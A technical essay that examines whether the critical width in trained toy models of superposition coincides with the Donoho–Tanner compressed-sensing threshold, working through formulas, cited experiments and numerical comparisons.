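Guo and colleagues derive the same formula in their appendix. For values uniform between 0 and 2, 4V and Q are both 4/3, so the prefactor is 1. The critical width for N = 10,000 and k = 50 is then 50 · ln 200, or about 265.

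This is twice the width at which storing a feature and dropping it result in the same loss for that feature. Storing the last feature also adds interference to all the others, so it reduces the total loss only once the loss from a stored feature is half that from a dropped one.

The formula also shows why the change is continuous. Below m*, the best fraction is f = m/m*, which rises in a straight line. With u = pQ for the loss of a dropped feature, the lowest loss is

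u(1 − m/(2m*)) for m ≤ m*, and u m*/(2m) for m ≥ m*.

At m*, both expressions equal u/2 and have the same slope, but their curvatures differ. Physicists call such a change second-order, unlike the first-order jump in the two-feature diagram.

### How accurate the formula is

Guo and colleagues don't report a measured value of m* for this example, and say they extracted only its trend from their diagrams. In one comparison, though, they count the networks with 350 or more dimensions as fully represented. This suggests the transition is at or below about 350, at most a third above the formula's value of 265.

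Part of the difference may come from the assumption that interference is small. At m = 265, with all features stored, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.5, half the average value of an active feature. Minimizing the loss numerically without this assumption gives a critical width of about 340 if exactly 50 features are active, and roughly 360 if the number of active features varies as it does in the experiment. Both values are again calculated from the theory of Guo and colleagues, and they agree better with the experiment than 265 does.

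The formula is also wrong about how the prefactor depends on the features' values. According to the formula, m* should increase with the variance V and fall to zero when all active features have the same value, but in experiments with k = 16, m* decreased with V. When V is zero, a longer direction can cancel the effect of the offset exactly. The leading term of the loss then vanishes, and terms that the formula omits determine the critical width. The full approximation, solved numerically, has the correct trend.

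The evidence for the scaling with k log(N/k) is stronger than the evidence for the prefactor. When Guo and colleagues divided m by k log(N/k), the transitions for different k occurred at about the same value. All these networks had N = 10,000, so the comparison mainly tests the dependence on k.

Guo and colleagues suggest a second interpretation of the scaling, in which m* is also the width below which a fixed set of directions stops being readable in one step. They base this on the proof by Ivanitskiy and colleagues that a one-step readout can identify on the order of m/log N active features. The interpretation can hold only up to a constant factor. In the running example, one-step thresholding needs about 2,500 random dimensions to identify every active feature correctly, even when features are either 0 or 1, which is about seven times the width at which the trained networks store all features.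 The networks can store them at the smaller width because, under squared error, a feature can be worth storing even if its readout is often inaccurate.

### How the loss changes at the transition

Far below m*, most features are dropped, and the average loss per feature is close to

(4/3) · k/N.

It grows in proportion to the number of active features and depends only weakly on m. Far above m*, all of the loss comes from stored features, and for these activations it approaches

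(2/3) · k²/(mN) · ln(N/k).

At N = 10,000, k = 50 and m = 1,000, the second formula gives a loss of about 0.0009, compared with 0.0066 for dropping a feature. Doubling the number of dimensions halves this loss. Doubling the number of active features multiplies it by about 3.5 rather than 4, because of the logarithm.

The trained networks followed both laws, although their loss above m* was slightly lower than the full approximation predicted. Guo and colleagues traced the difference to the shape of the interference distribution. On inactive features, only large positive interference gets past the ReLU, and training produced fewer large positive values than a normal distribution would have. The variance was already at its minimum, so training could reduce the loss further only by changing the distribution's shape. This skew disappears as m/N tends to zero.

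The number of active features can also vary more than it would if the features were independent. In tests with k = 20, greater variation raised m*, and it also raised the loss above the transition. Inputs with many active features have more interference, and the network must use the same lengths and offsets for all inputs.

### Features with unequal frequencies

Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others by setting the probability of feature i proportional to i^(−ε). With N = 10,000 and k = 10, a larger ε raised the critical width and lowered the loss.

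The critical width rises because storing a rare feature reduces the loss by less than storing a common one. Dropping feature i adds about 4pᵢ/3 to the loss, so the network stores the most frequent features first and needs more dimensions before it stores the rarest ones.

The loss falls because frequent features receive a larger share of the dimensions. Guo and colleagues measure this share with the leverage score, which lies between 0 and 1 for each feature. The scores of all features sum to m. When m is much smaller than r, the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with the others is roughly 1 divided by its score. Frequent features have higher scores and therefore less interference to filter out, so their offsets are closer to zero and their directions are slightly shorter.

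A calculation that assumes small differences in frequency correctly predicts the direction of all these changes but overestimates their size. The overestimate is unsurprising, because even at ε = 0.2 the most frequent feature is about five times as common as the average one.

The transition persists only if frequencies are not too unequal. Up to an ε of about 1, the lengths in a narrow network still form two groups. At ε = 2, they vary continuously from one feature to the next, and m* is no longer well defined.

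Guo and colleagues list further limits. They assume that features correspond to single directions, allow only simple correlations between features, and study the average loss over all inputs instead of the loss on a finite data set. They have not tested whether the transition occurs in other architectures or with other loss functions.

### The symmetric solution

Two years earlier, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger had analysed large toy models in *The Persian Rug*, assuming that all features are treated alike. Their decoder had its own matrix instead of Wᵀ. After training, the product of the two matrices had nearly equal diagonal entries, the offsets were nearly equal and negative, and the interference was close to normally distributed. With 512 features and a density of 0.045, for example, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the offsets were −0.18 ± 0.01.

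If every feature has the same diagonal entry, offset and interference variance, only these three numbers affect the loss. For features uniform between 0 and 1, the interference has a variance of at least

(p/3 − p²/4)(N/m − 1)

relative to the signal. The first factor is the variance of a single feature, and the bound is reached by a tight frame. Cowsik and colleagues constructed such a frame from m rows of a Hadamard matrix and optimized the other two numbers. The resulting matrix looks like a woven carpet, hence the title. It has the same loss as the trained networks, which is good evidence that the detailed pattern of overlaps has little effect.

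They also derived how the loss depends on sparsity. The loss is of order p when m/N is much smaller than p, and of order p²N/m, up to logarithmic factors, when m/N is much larger than p. Since k = pN, both scalings agree with the laws that Guo and colleagues found on either side of m*.

For narrow networks, however, the two studies disagree about how much individual features differ. Cowsik and colleagues saw large differences between features in networks with 128 features when p and m/N were both small, but attributed them to the networks' small size because they faded in larger ones. Guo and colleagues found a clear split at N = 10,000 whenever m was below m*. The training methods may partly explain the disagreement, since one study used separate encoding and decoding matrices and the other a single shared one. Comparing losses would not easily settle the question, because in very narrow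 networks the loss is close to that of dropping every feature, whether or not the features differ.

### Loss that falls as 1/m

In a second earlier study, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined how the loss falls with m when feature i is active with a probability proportional to 1/i^α. They controlled the number of stored features through the optimizer. Weight decay, which shrinks all feature vectors at each step, made networks drop rare features. A modified rule that pulls the length of every vector towards 1 made them store nearly all features.

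When networks dropped the rare features, the loss was close to 4/3 times the total frequency of the dropped features, so it followed a power law in m only if the frequencies did. When networks stored nearly everything, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for many frequency distributions, because the average squared overlap of many directions in m dimensions is about 1/m. For α above about 1.5, it fell faster, roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues observed this rule in experiments and explained it with estimates of the overlaps, but did not derive it by solving the model.

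The 1/m law has the same origin as the one Guo and colleagues found above m*. Liu and colleagues pushed their networks into one regime or the other, so their experiments do not show where the change would happen by itself. Guo and colleagues found this critical width for training without weight decay. Weight decay makes networks drop features, so we should not expect the same width to hold for training that uses it.

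Liu and colleagues also examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or part of a word, as a feature and took its direction from the model's output matrix. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They fitted the loss with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^a and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04.

An exponent close to 1 is consistent with interference causing the loss, but other causes could also produce it. In these families, wider models also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues expect the loss from processing in the layers to fall at a similar rate. These models also provide no evidence about a critical width. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, which is near the largest exponent for which Guo and colleagues could define m*.

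### A calculated critical width for a language model

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) applies the idea of a critical width to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's loss often reaches a level that further training can't reduce. The paper proposes that this happens because the student has too few dimensions for all of the teacher's features and loses the least important ones.

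Sarkar and Deka assume that each dimension can hold 1/(p ln(1/p)) features. Storing N features then takes k ln(N/k) dimensions, which is the formula of Guo and colleagues with prefactor 1. Sarkar and Deka attribute this expression to Donoho's weak threshold, but that threshold is 2k ln(N/m) when the number of measurements m is small. Their formula fails for dense features because the capacity it gives per dimension goes to infinity as p approaches 1. Their table lists one feature per dimension for that case.

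To estimate N and k for the language model Pythia-410M, they trained sparse autoencoders on three of its layers. In layer 12, they counted 28,665 features, with 218 active on average, which gives a critical width of 1,065. The other two layers gave 1,147 and 1,186. All three critical widths are slightly above the model's actual width of 1,024.

These estimates depend heavily on the autoencoders, which all had the same dictionary size. For layer 8, the paper's text gives about 7,400 active features, but its table lists 235. With 7,400, the formula would give a critical width of about 10,600 instead of 1,147.

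Sarkar and Deka then trained five students with widths from 128 to 1,024. The final loss fell steadily from 1.32 to 0.59 nats per token as the width increased. Their predictions matched these losses well (R² = 0.993) after they fitted a scale factor and a constant, but the constant accounts for almost all of the widest student's loss. A smooth power law with three fitted numbers matched better (R² = 0.998), and these five values cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

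Sarkar and Deka also checked whether the students still represented six broad properties of a text, such as whether it was French or about sports. A linear classifier could still detect all six in the narrowest student, although the formula implies that this student had lost 88 percent of the teacher's features. They suggest that many fine-grained features support each broad property, so enough survive to keep it detectable. They did not test whether the individual features predicted to disappear were missing.

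The toy-model experiments are closer to the theory, because the true features are known. Across 48 settings with 10 to 40 features, the predicted and measured losses correlated at 0.93, but the predictions were systematically too high. Networks this small are also far from the limit in which the formula for the critical width applies.

Guo and colleagues cite the distillation results as consistent with their own. However, the critical width of 1,065 comes from the formula, and all five students are narrower than that, so the experiment could not have shown a change there. Testing the prediction would also require students wider than 1,065.

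## Whether the toy-model boundaries match the recovery threshold

If the toy model's boundaries were the Donoho–Tanner curve, the two problems would have to use the same linear map and decoder. Their boundaries would also have to mark the same event, be sharp for the same reason, and lie in the same place. We can check each of these conditions separately.

### A random matrix and a trained one

Both problems multiply a sparse vector by an m × N matrix, which is random in sparse recovery and trained in the toy model.

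A control experiment by Guo and colleagues shows how much this difference matters. They kept the random starting directions in W and trained only two numbers, a length and an offset, both shared by all features. Random directions of equal length behave almost like Gaussian columns, so ℓ1 minimization with this W should have its usual threshold. For 10,000 features with 50 active, the threshold is 307 measurements if the method requires nonnegative entries.

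The same fixed random matrix has the sparse recovery transition but not the toy model's. The network can no longer drop individual features, so it stores every feature at every width. The loss falls along a similarly bent curve, but without a phase change.

### Decoders of different strength

The toy model reads out its features with one linear map and a ReLU, and Elhage and colleagues do not expect it to be useful for sparse recovery. The model's phase boundaries also depend on the readout. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research repeated their experiments and reported, in a comment published with the paper, that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions.

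In the running example, switching from ℓ1 minimization to one-step thresholding requires about eight times as many dimensions. The natural counterpart of a toy-model boundary is therefore a threshold for one-step decoding. That threshold depends on how many errors we allow, which matters for the comparison.

### What happens at each boundary

At the Donoho–Tanner curve, the chance of recovering the whole vector exactly goes from almost 0 to almost 1. At the critical width m*, the last features gain a direction, but the network still reconstructs them inaccurately. According to the approximation by Guo and colleagues, the squared error of a stored feature at m* is still slightly more than half that of a dropped one.

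We can work out by hand how the two events differ in a network with two features and one dimension. If the second feature has an importance of 0.1, the boundary is at a density of 0.16. Below the boundary, the best W stores the features in opposite directions. If we freeze this W and decode with nonnegative ℓ1 minimization, we recover every input in which at most one feature is active, or 97 percent of inputs at the boundary. Above the boundary, the best W drops the second feature, and we recover only the 84 percent of inputs in which that feature is inactive. The recovery rate therefore falls from 97 to 84 percent at the boundary, a much smaller drop than the one from near-certain success to near-certain failure at the recovery threshold.

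Ivanitskiy and colleagues argue that the two ways of measuring success are connected. They ask which features are active instead of measuring squared error, and they allow only features of 0 or 1 because small active values would be impossible to detect. Their theorem applies to a W that is nearly a tight frame with small overlaps. Training on squared error tends to produce such a W, so a matrix that does well on one measure often does well on the other. This doesn't imply that matrices start to fail on both measures at the same width.

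### Where the sharpness comes from

Elhage and colleagues write the toy model's loss as a weighted sum of the losses on inputs with no active features, one active feature, two, and so on. Each weight is the probability of that number of active features, which is a polynomial in the density p. The loss for a fixed W and b is therefore also a polynomial in p, so it has no jumps or kinks. The success rate of ℓ1 minimization with a fixed matrix is a polynomial in p for the same reason.

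The toy model has sharp boundaries because the best W can change suddenly, even for N = 2. With ℓ1 minimization, the probability of recovery jumps only in the limit of large N.

When N is large and all features are equally important, the share of stored features rises continuously to 1 at m*, while the success rate of ℓ1 minimization jumps.

### Boundaries in the δ–ρ square

Since ρ = p/δ, we can draw the toy model's boundaries in the same square as the Donoho–Tanner curve. For equally important features, the simple solutions switch from dedicated dimensions to opposite pairs at p = 4/7, for any N and m. This boundary is the hyperbola ρ = 4/(7δ), which falls as δ increases. The Donoho–Tanner curve rises, so the two can meet only once. With nonnegative entries, they cross near δ = 0.75 and ρ = 0.76.

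For two features in one dimension, δ is 1/2 and the boundary between dedicated and superposed features is at ρ = 8/7. This point is outside the square, because a ρ above 1 means more active features than dimensions. The boundary therefore cannot be the recovery threshold.

The boundary at m* is a better candidate because it separates dropped features from stored ones and has a fixed position in the square for large N. Exact one-step thresholding has no such position, because a single error among N features counts as a failure. The toy model's loss is an average over features, so it barely changes as N grows at fixed δ and ρ. In Guo and colleagues' approximation, the loss curves for different N coincided once N was large. Trained networks with features of equal length also approached a limit, though the researchers had to extrapolate to find it.

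### The shared k log(N/k) scaling

The best argument for a match is that m* grows like k log(N/k), as does the number of measurements needed in compressed sensing. Guo and colleagues suggest that one-step thresholding also stops working at m*, which would strengthen the argument. But the theorem they cite gives only a sufficient condition, so it does not show that thresholding fails at smaller widths.

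Li and colleagues did prove such a failure for random directions, but their much higher threshold is for reading every feature correctly. When k is a fixed share of N, their threshold grows like k log k, while m* grows in proportion to k.

The suggestion works better if we allow a few errors. Suppose all active features equal 1, so the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/m). The number of inactive features whose interference exceeds 1 is then roughly N·exp(−m/(2k)). It is small compared with k if

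m > 2k ln(N/k).

Above this width, and for very sparse features, a cutoff slightly below 1 finds almost all active features and adds few false ones.

Guo and colleagues' approximation gives the same width for m*, although they do not do this calculation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the interference. To keep the error on inactive features small, the offset must remove interference up to about t = σ√(2 ln(N/k)), since otherwise far more than k inactive features would have errors. The readout of an active feature with value v is then proportional to v − t, or zero if v is below t.

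If every active feature equals 1 and t is below 1, a longer direction can compensate exactly for the subtraction, so storing a feature removes nearly all of its error. Once t exceeds 1, storing it removes almost none. When all features are stored, σ² = k/m, so t reaches 1 at m = 2k ln(N/k). This is the critical width for equal active values in the limit of extreme sparsity.

The ℓ1 threshold, approximately 2k ln(N/m), approaches the same expression as the features become sparser, because ln(m/k) becomes negligible compared with ln(N/k). All three boundaries therefore have the same leading term in this special case.

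For active values uniform between 0 and 2, the result is different because a larger t erases more of the small values. Storing a fraction f of the features lowers the loss by an amount proportional to f(2 − t)(4 + t)². For a given m, f is proportional to t², so the best t maximizes t²(2 − t)(4 + t)². This gives t = 1.43, and f reaches 1 at

m* ≈ 1.30 · k ln(N/k).

Guo and colleagues' formula has a prefactor of 1 because its derivation assumes that t is small. For the running example, the corrected prefactor gives 344, close to the value of about 340 found by solving their full approximation numerically.

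### The widths side by side

For N = 10,000 and k = 50, the boundaries are:

| Boundary | Active values | Width |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 minimization, nonnegative entries | any positive values | 307 |
| ℓ1 minimization, either sign | any | 354 |
| One-step thresholding, every feature correct | all equal | about 2,500 |
| One-step thresholding, few errors (limit formula) | all equal | 530 |
| m*, formula of Guo and colleagues | uniform, 0 to 2 | 265 |
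| m*, full approximation | uniform, 0 to 2 | 340 to 360 |
| m*, trained networks | uniform, 0 to 2 | at or below about 350 |
| m*, full approximation | all equal | about 575 |

The second value for thresholding applies only to much sparser features. At 530 dimensions in the running example, even the best cutoff would produce about 30 errors per input, although only 50 features are active.

For uniform activations, m* is very close to the ℓ1 thresholds, and not only at k = 50. With 10 active features, ℓ1 minimization needs about 84 measurements for nonnegative entries and 95 for entries of either sign, and the corrected formula puts m* near 90. From these numbers alone, it would be reasonable to conclude that the boundaries match.

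### What moves each boundary

If they were the same boundary, a change in the data that moved one would also move the other. For a Gaussian matrix, the success of ℓ1 minimization depends only on the number of nonzero entries and, if the method requires nonnegative entries, on their signs. The boundaries of the toy model depend on much more:

| Change, with k fixed | Toy model | ℓ1 minimization with a Gaussian matrix |
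|---|---|---|
| More spread in the active values | m* falls | no change |
| More unequal feature frequencies | m* rises | no change |
| Importance of the second of two features, from 1 to 0.1 | boundary moves from p = 0.57 to 0.16 | no change |

The clearest test is to change the spread of the active values. Replacing uniformly distributed values with equal ones raises m* in the full approximation from about 340 to 575, but does not change the ℓ1 thresholds, which are 307 and 354. The trained networks of Guo and colleagues showed the same trend. The closeness of m* to the ℓ1 thresholds for uniformly distributed values is therefore a coincidence of that distribution.

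The ℓ1 threshold stays the same when some positions are nonzero more often than others, because all columns of a Gaussian matrix have the same distribution.

Variation in the number of active features separates the two boundaries less clearly. It raises m* slightly and also blurs the ℓ1 transition.

Giving each entry its own penalty can make ℓ1 minimization depend on importance or frequency. That would be a different recovery method with a different threshold, and someone would have to choose the penalties.

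### Whether universality covers a learned matrix

The theorem by Oymak and Tropp does not apply to a trained W, because it requires independent entries and training makes the entries of W depend on each other. W could still share the ℓ1 threshold of random matrices, even if the toy model's own boundary lies elsewhere, but the theorem does not establish this.

The most obvious effect of training is that W becomes nearly a tight frame, but this does not change what ℓ1 minimization can recover. We can turn any random matrix with full rank into a tight frame by multiplying it on the left by an invertible matrix, and this multiplication leaves the ℓ1 solution unchanged. Tightness therefore helps only the one-step readout.

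Training can affect the ℓ1 threshold only by changing the null space. Guo and colleagues found a skew in the interference that grows with m/N, which is one sign of such a change. At m/N = 0.035, near m* in the running example, the skew should be small, so the Gaussian threshold is a reasonable guess. The guess is less safe at larger m/N, especially for nonnegative vectors, because a suitable pattern of overlaps can raise their threshold far above the Gaussian one, as the low-frequency Fourier matrix shows.

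The theorem by Dudeja and colleagues comes closer to covering a trained W because it includes nearly deterministic tight frames. But it requires every overlap to be small, whereas Guo and colleagues measured the average overlap. It also requires random signs, while the toy model's features are always positive and training adapts W to that. The theorem does not cover plain ℓ1 minimization.

Some trained matrices have a different threshold. Elhage and colleagues found that networks store features as opposite pairs over a wide range of densities. If 5,000 dimensions hold N = 10,000 features this way, the matrix is a tight frame with columns of equal length, but nonnegative ℓ1 minimization fails whenever both features of a pair are active. With k active features placed at random, the chance that no pair has both features active is about exp(−k²/(2N)), which falls to one half at k = 118. A Gaussian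 matrix of the same size recovers almost every nonnegative vector with up to 2,790 nonzero entries.

The pairs do even worse when entries can have either sign. A positive value of one feature gives the same measurement as an equally large negative value of its partner. The sum of absolute values is also the same, so ℓ1 minimization never has a unique solution unless x is zero.

When features have unequal frequencies, the positions of the nonzero entries are also related to W. Frequent features take up more of the space and therefore overlap less with others. Guo and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found small, nearly equal overlaps among the most frequent features. Since these features are active most often, ℓ1 minimization might need fewer measurements than with a Gaussian matrix. But the directions of frequent features are also slightly shorter, which makes these features harder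 to recover. Theory does not yet determine which effect is stronger.

### Decoding a trained W with ℓ1 minimization

Researchers could settle much of this by training toy models at several widths, freezing each W, and using ℓ1 minimization to recover new sparse vectors x from Wx. They could then plot the success rates on the δ–ρ square beside those of Gaussian matrices of the same size. Guo and colleagues used the network's own readout in their experiments, so their results do not settle the question.

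The test should vary the number of active features separately from the number used in training. For example, a network with 1,000 dimensions, trained on 10,000 features with 50 active on average, is well above m*, so it stores every feature. If its W acts like a Gaussian matrix, recovery should succeed up to about 241 nonzero entries for nonnegative vectors and about 189 for vectors with random signs. The second prediction is safer because random signs remove any connection between the signs and the training data. Failure at far fewer nonzero entries would mean that training had created groups of directions with large overlaps, as in the opposite pairs.

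Below m*, whether recovery succeeds depends mainly on the dropped features. If the network stores a fraction f of the features, the chance that it stores all k active features is about fᵏ. With 50 active features, this is 0.5 percent for f = 0.9 and 61 percent for f = 0.99. Recovery of the whole vector should therefore almost always fail until m is within a few percent of m*.

The stored part of the vector should be easier to recover. Below m*, f is roughly m/m*, so the stored features form a smaller problem with about fN entries, fk of them active. Its ratios are δ = m*/N and ρ = k/m*, whatever m is. For uniform activations, they are about 0.034 and 0.147. The threshold on ρ at this δ is 0.168 for nonnegative entries and 0.140 for entries of either sign, so ℓ1 minimization should usually recover the stored part if it uses nonnegativity. At small widths, the trained networks stored fewer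 features per dimension than this estimate assumes, which moves the stored part further into the region where recovery succeeds.

If these predictions hold, the experiment could mislead. With uniform activations and 50 active features, nonnegative ℓ1 minimization would begin to recover the whole vector at a width of about 350. This is close enough to the Gaussian value of 307 to look like a match, but the cause would be the zero columns. Training the networks on equal active values would separate the two explanations, because recovery should then begin only near 575, even though ℓ1 minimization with a Gaussian matrix still succeeds from 307.

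The experiment should also leave the column lengths unchanged. The columns for dropped features often have lengths near zero rather than exactly zero. If all columns were rescaled to length 1, ℓ1 minimization might recover features that the network had effectively discarded.

### A shared form without a shared location

A weaker claim, that the two boundaries follow the same scaling law for a common reason, is better supported. In both problems, a sparse vector creates small, roughly normal overlaps with many inactive columns, and the largest of these overlaps must stay below a fixed level. Normal tails make this requirement depend on the logarithm of the number of columns. The same reasoning applies to many ways of decoding a sparse vector, so the logarithm is weak evidence for any closer connection.

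The data collapse that Guo and colleagues found is not much stronger evidence. At N = 10,000, the ratio of the ℓ1 threshold for nonnegative entries to k ln(N/k) falls from 1.22 to 1.16 as k rises from 10 to 50. A change this small would be hard to see in a plot, so the collapse is compatible with both a fixed multiple of k ln(N/k) and the shape of the Donoho–Tanner curve.

The comparison remains difficult for much sparser features. With one active feature in a million, nonnegative ℓ1 minimization needs about 20 measurements per active feature. The limit formulas for m* give about 18 dimensions per active feature for uniform activations and 28 for equal ones. This difference of about 10 is still larger than the gap between either estimate and the ℓ1 threshold.

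The two boundaries do not show universality in the physicists' weaker sense either, because the transitions have different forms near the threshold. Just below m*, the share of features that are not stored is proportional to the distance from m*, while the success rate of ℓ1 minimization jumps from 0 to 1.
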